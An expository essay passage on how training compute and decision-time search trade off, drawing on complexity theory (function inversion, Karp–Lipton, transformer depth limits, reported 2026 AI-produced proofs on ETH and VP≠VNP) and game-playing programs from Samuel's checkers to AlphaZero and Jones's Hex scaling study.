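In AlphaZero, programmers wrote the rules that determine which line of play to extend next and when to stop. A language model that reasons in writing has no such program. The same network produces every word, whether it is proposing an approach, checking a result or starting again. It learned to do these things in training, partly from examples and partly from reward. A critic can therefore say that a reasoning model has only a policy, and that its apparent search is more of the policy's learned behavior.

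This argument has a more general form. If a system always improves its first answer with ten steps of optimization, an engineer can write those steps out as ten extra layers of a network. The whole system then becomes a single forward pass with the same answers and the same amount of computation. From the outside, a policy and any search with a fixed procedure and budget are both functions from questions to answers.

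Both arguments are right that search and policies need not be different kinds of machinery. But learning how to carry out a procedure is different from carrying it out. Someone who learned long division at school knows the method by habit, but still has to divide 7,392 by 56 digit by digit, because each step needs the remainder from the one before. Similarly, training can give a language model the habit of trying a second approach when the first fails, but the model cannot try either approach on a particular problem until it has seen the problem.

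But not all written reasoning is search. A model may write out a proof it has memorized, or work through a single calculation, such as long division, without considering alternatives. Greenblatt found that irrelevant numbers in the prompt raised a model's score, so even meaningless text can help. The amount of text therefore shows roughly how much a model computed, but not whether it compared alternatives.

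### Defining the division by when the computing happens

The best way to defend the division is to drop the idea of two modules and ask only when a system computes and whether more computation at that point would help. Let A(C, t) be a system's average performance on a set of problems after training compute C, when it may spend decision-time compute t on each problem. If A rises with t, the system can make use of decision-time compute, while if A stays flat, it has only what it prepared during training.

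The rate of exchange then has an exact meaning for small changes:

rate of exchange = (gain in A per extra unit of C) / (gain in A per extra unit of t)

Suppose one more unit of training compute would raise the score by 0.02 points, and one more unit of decision-time compute on every problem would raise it by 0.5 points. The unit of training compute can then replace 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 units of decision-time compute per problem. The two options use the same total compute for 25 problems, and training uses less for more than 25. Measuring this trade-off does not require knowing how the system works internally.

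The definition keeps the economic part of the original question, including Newell's trade-off curve, the break-even point and the problem of deciding how long to think. It also makes predictions, as Melnikoff and Bargh demand. A system whose performance rises with t should get worse under time pressure, while a system on the flat part of its curve should not get worse until the deadline is too short for even its first answer. The Sokoban network clearly benefits from decision-time compute, although it was trained as a policy and has no separate planner.

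The definition doesn't make some distinctions that people often want. It doesn't separate search from other useful calculation, so long division counts alongside tree search. It also misses look-ahead inside a fixed-length forward pass, where t cannot vary, so the Leela network would count as a pure policy. Finding out whether a network contains a learned optimizer still requires examining its internals.

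A system that benefits from more computing time may still be unable to take on a new goal the way a route planner can. The Sokoban network benefits from more time, but it uses that time to work out how to get boxes onto targets, and it can't be given another goal just by replacing a formula.

It is also not always clear when a question "arrives". A chess player who studies an opponent's favorite opening the night before a game is working on a problem she only partly knows. A student's work on one exercise may supply half the answer to the next, and people in Gershman and Goodman's experiment seemed to reuse an earlier judgment in this way. In such cases it is more useful to ask how many later questions will share the result. Computation used for a single question is decision-time compute, and computation used for millions is training. Much of what people do in a day falls between the two,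 because they use the result for a handful of questions.

Under this definition, the claim that every compute-bounded agent must balance the two also weakens. If more thinking would not improve an agent's answers on the problems it faces, the agent has nothing to balance. Its performance curve may be flat because the problems are easy, because training has already covered them, or because the agent is badly designed and cannot use the extra time. A better design would restore the trade-off only in the last case.

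## What complexity theory proves about replacing search with preparation

The dispute over how far training can replace search becomes partly mathematical once we separate the computation an agent does before a question arrives from the computation it does after. Suppose an agent can prepare for as long as it likes but can store only a limited amount of what it works out. For some problems, it provably can't answer every question quickly. For others, whether it can depends on conjectures, and in October 2026 AI systems disproved one that complexity theorists had relied on for decades.

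### Inverting a function with stored advice

The clearest results concern inverting a function. Let f turn each number from 1 to N into a number in the same range, and suppose computing f(x) takes one step. Inverting f means finding, for a given y, an x for which f(x) = y. Password cracking is an example, because many websites store only a scrambled version of each password, and a thief who steals it wants the original.

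Let M be the number of entries the agent can store, and T the number of steps it takes once it has y. An agent with no storage has to try about N candidates, while one with N entries can look up any answer immediately.

The options in between are easiest to see when f is a permutation, meaning that each y comes from exactly one x. Applying f repeatedly then leads around a loop back to the start. Before any question arrives, the agent goes around every loop, marks every thousandth number, and stores each marked number with the previous one. To invert y, it applies f repeatedly until it reaches a mark, jumps back to the previous mark, and applies f from there until it finds the number that f maps to y. This takes about 1,000 steps and N/1,000 stored entries, so M × T = N.

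A random function is harder, because several inputs can share an output. Two chains that meet stay together from then on and cover the same numbers twice. In 1980 the cryptographer Martin Hellman got around this by using many small tables, each built from a slightly altered version of f, so that chains in different tables can cross without merging. Each table has m chains of t steps and stores only the two ends of each chain. Chains in a table start to merge heavily once m × t² exceeds about N, so Hellman set m × t² = N. One table then covers about m × t numbers, and t tables cover a large part of the range. As *Improved Time-Space Tradeoffs for 3SUM-Indexing* (2025) describes, the agent searches each of the t tables in about t steps. This gives

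M = m × t and T = t², so T × M² = (m × t²)² = N²

For N = 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, the balanced choice sets both m and t to the cube root of N, about 10,000. The agent builds 10,000 tables of 10,000 chains, each 10,000 steps long. It stores about 10⁸ entries and takes about as many steps per question. *Data Structures Meet Cryptography* (2019) notes that preparation typically takes about N steps, and that many inversions share this work. Since trying candidates one by one takes N/2 steps on average, the steps saved match those used in preparation after about two questions.

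In 1991 Amos Fiat and Moni Naor extended the method to every function, but with a worse tradeoff, T × M³ = N³. The table shows balanced choices of T and M for N = 2⁴⁰.

| Method | Works for | Stored entries | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every candidate | any function | none | 10¹² |
| Fiat and Naor | any function | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| Hellman | random functions | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |
| Marks on loops | permutations | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
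| Full table | any function | 10¹² | 1 |

Memory and decision-time compute can therefore replace each other, but the rate varies. With a tenth of the memory, an agent using Hellman's method needs a hundred times as many steps, or only ten times as many on a permutation.

Andrew Yao proved in 1990 that no method can do much better than M × T = N on a random permutation. An agent with 10⁸ entries needs at least about 10⁴ steps per question, however long it prepares. The marking method reaches this limit, which settles the question for permutations. For random functions a wide gap remains, because Hellman's method takes 10⁸ steps with the same memory. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul (2026), in *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime*, matched Yao's bound for general functions for the first time, but only when T is very small and the memory is close to that of a full table. They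 also explain why nobody has raised the bound since 1990: any improvement would imply new limits on circuits, which are notoriously hard to prove. For quantum computers, *Tight Quantum Time-Space Tradeoffs for Function Inversion* (2020) proves that M × T + T² must be at least about N, which again means about 10⁴ steps with 10⁸ entries.

Whether the stored tables are worth having also depends on what memory costs. Amirazizi and Hellman (1988), in *Time-Memory-Processor Trade-offs*, argued that the usual time-memory tradeoffs have no asymptotic advantage over exhaustive search. As a rough illustration, if a simple processor costs about as much as one stored entry, the budget for Hellman's tables would buy 10⁸ processors. Together they could try all trillion candidates in about 10⁴ steps each, far sooner than one processor could find the answer with the tables. But they would perform 10,000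 times as many total operations, so an agent short of energy would still prefer the tables.

### Why Yao's bound needs no unproved assumption

Yao's result follows from how much information a random permutation contains. Suppose a small set of notes and a fast procedure together invert the permutation. Someone could then describe the permutation by writing down the notes and leaving out some of the values, which a reader could recover by running the procedure. Each run consults up to T values, so the writer can safely leave out about N/T of them. A typical random permutation has no description much shorter than the full list, so the notes must be at least about as long as the values they replace. M is therefore at least about N/T. Like Ginsberg's count of circuits, this argument holds however clever the agent is.

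Yao's argument applies only if f is a black box, meaning that the agent can compute f(x) but cannot learn anything from how f works. If the agent knows that f(x) = x + 17, it can invert f by subtracting 17 and needs neither memory nor search. The argument doesn't help prove that a particular function with a known formula is hard to invert.

Password cracking shows both when preparation helps and when it doesn't. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul report that crackers have widely used rainbow tables, a variation on Hellman's method. Crackers can limit the tables to short or highly structured passwords, which reduces N. Going from 2⁴⁰ candidates to 2³⁰ cuts Hellman's balanced point from 10⁸ table entries and 10⁸ steps to 10⁶ of each. Websites respond by "salting" passwords, adding a different random text to each one before scrambling it. Each user then has, in effect, a different function, so a table prepared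 for one is useless for the others.

### Small tables for satisfiability

Most questions are not black boxes. In *satisfiability*, for example, the question is a list of rules about n on/off switches. Each rule requires at least one of the switches it mentions to be in a given position, such as "switch 2 is off or switch 5 is on." The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. In the version called 3-SAT, each rule mentions at most three switches. Checking a proposed setting is easy, but there are 2ⁿ possible settings.

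A polynomial-time method is one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check has such a method. Satisfiability is as hard as any of these problems, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for all of them.

In 1980 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton studied what an agent could gain from stored notes. The notes could differ for each question length and take unlimited computation to produce, but they had to be of polynomial size, and the agent had to answer in polynomial time. Karp and Lipton proved that if such notes exist for satisfiability, the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. Michael Sipser strengthened the result to a collapse to the second level.

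The hierarchy ranks questions by how many times they alternate between "there is" and "for every". "Is there a setting that works?" is a first-level question, and "Is there a move that wins against every reply?" is a second-level one. Each further level adds another alternation, like another turn in a game.

The proof replaces search with a policy. With good notes for satisfiability, an agent can quickly find a good reply to a move, if one exists, by choosing its binary digits one at a time and using the notes to check whether a good reply is still possible. The question "Does every move have a good reply?" therefore becomes "Is there a small policy that gives a good reply to every move?", which starts with "there is" instead of "for every". Longer questions can be reduced to two levels by repeating this swap and merging neighboring parts of the same kind.

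Most complexity theorists expect that the hierarchy doesn't collapse and therefore that no such notes exist. This is unproven, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ, so it is weaker evidence than Yao's theorem. The result applies both to pure policies and to agents that combine the notes with any polynomial amount of search. Neither can solve every satisfiability problem unless the hierarchy collapses.

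### Preparing for half of a question

Often an agent knows part of a problem in advance. For example, a car maker knows which options fit together long before a customer orders a combination. In *Preprocessing of Intractable Problems* (2002), Marco Cadoli, Francesco Donini and colleagues built a theory of such cases by splitting each problem into a fixed part and a varying part. A problem is "compilable" if an agent can turn the fixed part into notes of polynomial size and then use them to solve the problem for any varying part in polynomial time.

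Some hard problems become easy this way. If customers only ask whether one particular option is available, there are no more questions than options. The company can then work out every answer once and store it, though each may take a long search.

If customers can ask about any combination, the number of questions is exponential, and compiling can fail. The proof uses a rulebook that contains every rule about three of n switches, which is 960 rules for ten switches. Each rule has its own tag and applies only when a question activates that tag. By activating the right tags, a question can reproduce any 3-SAT problem with n switches. The rulebook is the same for all these problems, so compact notes on it would be the notes that Karp and Lipton considered.

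A problem's hardness therefore doesn't determine how much preparation can help. Two equally hard problems can differ completely in how much of the work depends only on the part of the input known in advance.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Besides memory and total computation, a forward pass is limited by its fixed number of layers, which run one after another.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) proves that everything a transformer can compute in one pass is in the class TC⁰, if the transformer has a fixed number of layers and its numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ consists of what circuits can compute with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates, where each gate can count its active inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Multiplying two numbers of any length is in TC⁰, so the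 theory is consistent with GPT-2 Small learning to multiply nine-digit numbers without written steps.

Other tasks probably fall outside TC⁰. Suppose an agent is given a list of shuffles of five cups and must work out the cups' final order. It can combine neighboring shuffles in pairs, which halves the list each round, so 1,024 shuffles take ten rounds and longer lists take more. If TC⁰ is smaller than a related class called NC¹, as most complexity theorists expect, no fixed number of layers can handle lists of every length.

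The difficulty goes away if the model writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle and reads it back before the next one, because each step is then easy. Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes T steps can do whatever a circuit with T gates can do. Merrill and Sabharwal found in a separate 2024 paper that adding steps helps little if their number grows only logarithmically with the input's length, but that a number proportional to the length is enough for problems like the cups. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary programs can solve in polynomial time.

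These results constrain real models less than they may seem to. They describe a fixed network facing ever longer inputs, but real inputs have a maximum length. If a network can do one round of pairing per layer, 20 layers are enough for a million shuffles. The limit matters more for problems with no known shortcut of this kind, such as repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division by another number. The theorems also establish only that suitable network settings exist, not that training will find them. But when Li and colleagues trained small transformers on such problems, writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in networks with few layers.

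Running the same layers several times, as GPT-6 Astra reportedly does, relaxes the limit by giving a network more sequential steps. Filling the prompt with irrelevant numbers, as Greenblatt did, adds no sequential steps because the network processes the numbers in parallel, so it can help only with parallel work.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P versus NP only separates polynomial time from everything slower, but an agent deciding how to divide its effort would want to know how much slower. For this, complexity theorists use a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, for some fixed number c above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n switches in 2^(cn) steps. If ETH is true, better algorithms might reduce the constant in the exponent, but the growth would still be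 exponential.

OpenAI and Anthropic announced on October 26, 2026 that their AI systems had independently proved this false. Both companies published versions of their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, according to Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, a Russian news report. Both algorithms count the settings that obey all the rules, and take about

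2^(C × n × log log n / √log n) steps

where C is a constant. As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, so no fixed c can work.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's methods with a small example. There are three switches and two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both. The rules share switch 2, so the algorithm can't count the settings for each rule separately and multiply. It therefore replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend:

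(1 − d) × switch 2 + d × switch 3

When d = 0, this is the original problem. When d = 1, the second rule involves only switch 3, so the problem splits in two. Three settings of switches 1 and 2 obey the first rule and one setting of switch 3 obeys the second, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Between d = 0 and d = 1, the total follows the line 5 − 2d. The algorithm can use the line's value of 3 and slope of −2 at d = 1 to work back to d = 0 and get the true count, 5. Large problems require curves instead of lines, and most of the proof deals with keeping the number of points and slopes manageable.

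None of this makes any real search faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien computed from OpenAI's choice of parameters that the better of the algorithm's two versions still tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the switches and rules). No computer could store an input that large, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, or roughly 2²⁶⁶.

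Anthropic's algorithm also needs impossibly large inputs before its proved bound beats the best earlier methods. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) improved the algorithm, lowering this threshold from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰ for formulas with as many clauses as variables. For 3-SAT in general, the threshold is still estimated at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Better constants would not be enough to make the method practical, because Majdoddin proved that no algorithm in a broad family that includes Anthropic's can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

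### Which lower bounds fell

The refutation matters more for theory, because hundreds of results had the form "if the ETH is true, this problem takes at least this long". *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of them survive in a slightly weaker form if the ETH is replaced with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Under SH, no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict SH, because their exponent eventually grows faster than n^0.99, n^0.999 or n raised to any other fixed power below 1.

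The table shows what happens to three lower bounds. Here c is some positive constant, and ε can be any positive constant. The last problem is to choose one person from each of k groups of k people so that all those chosen know each other.

| Problem | Steps needed if the ETH held | Steps needed if the SH holds |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables | 2^(cn) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Shortest tour of n points in a plane | 2^(c√n) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
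| Choosing from k groups of k people | 2^(ck log k) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) |

The losses in the first two rows are small. With a million variables, n^0.99 is about 871,000, so the SH still rules out solving large enough 3-SAT problems with anything close to a manageable search. The third row also loses the logarithm. Brunner and colleagues note that Szeider has proposed keeping the old bound for that problem as a separate hypothesis.

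A few barriers have fallen. In Cluster Editing, the task is to add or remove at most k links in a network so that it splits into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. For more than a decade, the fastest known algorithm took about 1.62ᵏ steps, apart from a polynomial term, and the ETH ruled out any algorithm subexponential in k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives one by turning the problem into 3-SAT.

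The same approach doesn't yet work for every problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems in which the chosen points of a network must all be connected. The natural formula for this condition uses about n log n variables, and the extra variables cancel the gain from the new algorithms.

Yao's bound is unaffected because it doesn't depend on a conjecture. The Karp–Lipton theorem and the results on compiling also stand, since the new algorithms still take far longer than polynomial time. The limits on transformers depend on a different conjecture, about circuits with few layers.

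### VP ≠ VNP, and what is still open

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s. VP ≠ VNP concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. Each formula has two products for this grid and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for a 20-by-20 grid. A shortcut computes the determinant of an n-by-n grid in about n³ steps. The proofs show that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent in a number of steps polynomial in n.

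Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, by Anthropic's proof, a circuit for the permanent needs at least about exp((log n)^(4/3)) gates, leaving out a constant in the exponent. This equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). That power grows without limit, so no polynomial number of gates is enough, but it grows slowly, from about 1.9 when n is a thousand to about 2.4 when n is a million. The best known method takes around 2ⁿ steps, so the number of gates needed could be almost anywhere in between.

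This theorem applies to preparation because the circuit can be different for each n and can contain any constants, however long someone spent finding them. VP ≠ VNP therefore rules out small prepared circuits for the permanent, a specific function with a simple formula rather than a random one, and it does so without any unproved assumption. However, these circuits can only add and multiply. The theorem doesn't cover what a computer might achieve by also working with the individual binary digits of a number.

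P versus NP was still open in late November 2026. Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96 percent after the VP ≠ VNP result. Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford said that settling P versus NP would need new mathematical methods (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*).

Neither answer to P versus NP would fully settle whether preparation can replace search. If P = NP, a program could find any easily checked answer in polynomial time, but it would still have to do the work after the question arrived. If P ≠ NP, no single program can solve satisfiability questions of every length in polynomial time. Small tables, prepared separately for each length, might still allow polynomial-time solutions, though Karp and Lipton's theorem makes such tables unlikely.

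### From the worst case to everyday problems

Most of these theorems are about the hardest questions of a given length, and Yao's is about functions with no pattern. Everyday questions usually have patterns and are not the hardest of their length. Satisfiability programs routinely solve formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables that come from checking computer chips, yet they can fail on a random formula with several hundred. The practical formulas have regularities that the programs exploit, and a learned policy can exploit regularities too.

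An agent also needs good answers only to the questions it meets. Suppose a million out of a trillion possible questions make up 99 percent of those that come up. A million stored answers then cover that 99 percent, and Yao's bound matters only for the rest. An agent can also often accept an imperfect answer. A delivery driver loses little by taking a route that is 1 percent too long. But approximation doesn't always help. Brunner and colleagues show that if the SH holds, it remains nearly as hard to distinguish formulas whose rules can all be obeyed from those where every setting breaks at least some fixed fraction of them.

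Complexity theory mostly describes how work grows as problems get longer without limit, which can be a poor guide to the work needed at any particular length. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) could be refuted without making any formula that arises in practice easier to solve. Likewise, a problem whose work grows exponentially may cause no trouble for an agent that only meets small cases.

The theorems show that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no amount of training can produce compact, fast policies for every problem whose answers are easy to check. This limit matters more when an agent faces an opponent, because the opponent can look for inputs the agent handles badly, as the attackers of KataGo did.

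But a hybrid limited to polynomial time fails on the same hard questions, so this is not an argument for search either. Thinking longer helps an agent only where extra steps can make up for something it lacks, such as memory in Yao's setting or layers in a transformer. For the hardest satisfiability problems, as far as anyone knows, the number of extra steps needed grows too quickly for any real agent to take them.

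## What game-playing programs show about the rate of exchange

Complexity theory says little about how preparation and search trade off in the situations an agent usually meets. Board games are a good place to measure this. The rules supply a perfect world model, researchers can count the computation a program uses before and during a game, and matches put its strength on a common scale, usually the Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points above another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

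1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 percent, 200 points gives 76 percent and 400 points gives 91 percent.

Researchers disagree about whether the best design always lies between a pure policy and a pure search, and about how much search a given amount of preparation replaces.

### Samuel's stored searches

The first program to save the results of its own searches for later use was probably Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which ran on an IBM computer in the 1950s. As Samuel describes in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), the program usually looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and scored the resulting positions with a formula. It then saved the position it had searched from, with the score the search had produced.

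If a later search reached a saved position at the end of its three moves, the program used the saved score instead of the formula. That score already reflected three further moves, so the program in effect looked six moves ahead with little more work than looking three ahead. It also saved the new score, which could extend later searches by another three moves.

The memory tape held about 53,000 positions. To make room, the program gave each position an age, halved the age whenever it used the position, and deleted positions that grew too old. It learned to play very good openings and to recognize most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its play in the middle of the game improved little. Samuel estimated that improving it would take at least 20 times as many positions.

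When every available move led to a won position, the stored scores also failed to favor the move that made progress. Samuel fixed this by shrinking a score slightly for every move it was passed back, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one. The chess network without search had the same problem decades later.

His second method needed far less memory. The program adjusted the weights in its scoring formula to bring a position's immediate score closer to the score found by looking ahead. In modern terms, it distilled its searches into a value function. After 8 to 10 hours of play, a learning program could play better than the person who wrote it.

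### One pass through the AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go, uses the same idea with a neural network in place of Samuel's formula. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, played only Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the method as a loop in which the network guides a tree search and then learns from the search's results.

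The search consists of many tries, each of which follows one line of play to a position that the search has not yet examined. At every position along the way, it takes the move with the highest selection score:

selection score of move a = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions reached through move a, P(a) is the network's probability for that move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries from that position. The constant c controls how much the search explores. The first term favors moves that have led to high-value positions. The second favors moves to which the network assigns a high probability but which the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often.

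Here is an example with invented numbers, where c is 1.5 and the search has made 16 tries. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

| Move | Network's probability | Tries | Average value | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 + 0.30 = 0.10 |

The network ranked A first, but the next try goes to B. If that try leads to a new position that the network values at 0.50 for the player choosing the move, B's average rises to (4 × 0.30 + 0.50) / 5 = 0.34. If the averages stayed at these levels, about 29 of the first 100 tries would go to A, 69 to B and 2 to C, and the program would most likely play B.

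When the game is over, training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − the sum over moves of π(a) × log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game, v is the value the network predicted, p(a) is the network's probability for a move, and π(a) is that move's share of the search's tries. The full formula also has a term that keeps the network's weights small. With the probabilities in the table, the second part of the loss is 1.02. If training changed them to 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08, it would fall to 0.85. The next search from a similar position would then start with a higher probability for B and could use more of its tries to explore what happens after B.

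During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 search simulations for each move, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. It started from random play, and after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

### Expert and apprentice

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same loop and named it Expert Iteration. A network, the apprentice, learns to imitate a tree search, the expert, which uses the network's suggestions. They compared the network and the search to fast and slow thinking in people. A strong player's intuition picks out the lines worth analyzing, and repeated analysis improves that intuition.

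They tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagons. On a nine-by-nine board, they first trained an apprentice on 400,000 moves, each chosen by a plain search with 10,000 simulations. Playing without search, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. Producing the training data took 400,000 searches, so by the earlier break-even rule, this preparation starts to save compute only after at least 400,000 moves.

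The apprentice was far more useful when it guided a search. Search guided by the apprentice beat plain search in 97 percent of games, even though running the network halved the search speed. Plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56 percent of games against the original. In Elo terms, the apprentice added about 600 points and the doubling about 42. If every further doubling added another 42, plain search would need roughly 20,000 times as many simulations to match the guided search, and the gains would probably shrink well before that.

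Later in training, apprentices playing without search comfortably beat earlier experts that used search. This result supports the view that training can absorb the gains from search, as long as each new search still finds improvements.

### How much search adds to a trained network

Silver and colleagues also trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days. Its rating was 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and 3,055 without search, when the network always played the move it gave the highest probability. Under the rating formula, this gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search, though the formula isn't reliable for gaps this large.

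Even so, the network alone, using a single forward pass per move, was almost as strong as the AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144 and ran its search on 176 graphics processors. Better training had achieved this in two years, and adding search to the new network made it much stronger.

These ratings don't give a rate of exchange, because nobody measured how much more training the network would have needed to reach 5,185 without search. They also compare only two amounts of search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* reports measurements for amounts in between, using a network of 6.3 million parameters that learned chess in two and a half days on hardware rented for $43. Its ratings come from matches against Stockfish 13, an older version of the engine.

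| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first hundred searches improved this program more than the next 99,900 did. A small part of the decline may come from how the program ran the two largest searches. It followed several lines at once to save time, so it chose some before it had the results of others.

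### How much to search while learning

AlphaZero's designers also had to decide how much to search during training. Longer searches give the network better moves to imitate, but fewer of them. *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (Moerland, Deichler and colleagues, 2020) tested this trade-off by giving an AlphaZero-style agent a fixed total time for planning, learning and acting, and varying the number of simulated lines it examined before each action.

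| Task | Total time | Best number of lines |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 seconds | 8 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill by rocking back and forth | 150 minutes | 32 |
| Steering a simulated car to a ball | 270 minutes | 32 |

In the steering task, the agent completed 750 episodes when it examined 16 lines per action, 332 with 32 lines and 93 with 128. With 16 lines, its policy quickly became confident but settled on worse behavior, probably because the short searches gave it unreliable moves to learn from. With 128 lines, the policy learned more from each episode but had too few episodes.

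Moerland and colleagues concluded that the best decisions require both planning and learning, and suggested that this may help explain why people have both fast and slow thinking. The experiment is too small to support such broad claims. It used three simple tasks and repeated each setting three times, and the researchers did not tune the agent's other settings separately for each amount of search.

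It also measured a narrower tradeoff than the one between preparation and explicit search. Every search both chose an action and produced a training example, so longer searches reduced the amount of training. An agent that has finished training doesn't face that conflict, because it can use any spare time before a move to search longer without losing what it has learned.

Even as a guide to training, "in the middle" covers a wide range. AlphaZero used 800 tries per move for chess, and AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 for Go, which is 200 times the eight that worked best for the pole. Nobody has shown that either number was best for its game, but both programs would probably have learned poorly with only eight.

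The searches most useful for playing may also differ from those most useful for learning. In one experiment in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, a learned controller gave contested positions more search and clear ones less. For about the same total search, its move preferences came closer to those of a very deep search, which is desirable in a real game. But networks trained on its games were 60 to 100 points weaker, possibly because the short searches mostly repeated the network's existing move preferences and so taught it little.

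### Jones's rate of exchange

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search a finished program can give up if it has had more training. Jones trained about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved copies of the networks at different points in training, which produced 2,800 players, and rated the players on each board size by having each play every other 1,024 times.

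In the range where players were still improving, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. All the players searched 64 positions per move in training. To measure the trade-off, Jones tested players on the 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions, and found the combinations of training and search that reached each level of strength with the least compute.

At equal strength, ten times as much training compute replaced about fifteen times as much decision-time compute. If C is training compute and t is decision-time compute per move, this means that

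t is proportional to 1 / C^1.18

because 10^1.18 is about 15. Replacing a 512-position search with a single evaluation of the same network would, at this rate, take about 200 times as much training.

Jones had expected improving play to take much less compute at decision time than in training, and was surprised that the two kinds of compute replaced each other so evenly. Jones's suggested explanation is that search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves for all of them.

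The trade-off was measured in one game, on one board size, with fairly short searches. It also has a floor, because a program cannot search fewer than one position. 9×9 Hex is a much smaller problem than chess or Go, and the best programs matched a perfect player after as little as three hours of training on one graphics processor.

### What the rate implies for the best balance

Like the break-even point, the best balance depends on how many moves lie ahead. Suppose a program trained with 1 trillion units of compute needs 10,000 units per move to reach a certain strength. The table lists other combinations that give the same strength, calculated from Jones's rate. All the numbers except the rate are invented.

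| Training (trillions) | Per move | Total for 100 million moves (trillions) | Total for 10 billion moves (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150,000 | 15.1 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.0 | 101 |
| 10 | 667 | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| 100 | 44 | 100 | 100.4 |

The second row uses the least compute for 100 million moves, and the third row, with a fifteenth as much search per move, uses the least for 10 billion. In both cases, the best row splits its compute fairly evenly between training and search.

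Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the general rule. If multiplying training compute by 10^β lets an agent divide its decision-time compute by 10^α, the cheapest design spends this share of the total on training:

α / (α + β)

At Jones's rate, α is 1.18 and β is 1, so training's share is 54 percent. The formula doesn't include the number of moves, so the share is the same for an agent that makes a thousand moves and one that makes a trillion. But if the number of moves rises a hundredfold, the best design uses about 8 times as much training and a twelfth as much search per move.

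This is the best argument from games for a universal balance, but it depends on the rate staying constant. An agent with enough moves still to make will eventually reach the minimum of one evaluation per move and become a pure policy. After that, more training can still improve its play, but it can't reduce search any further.

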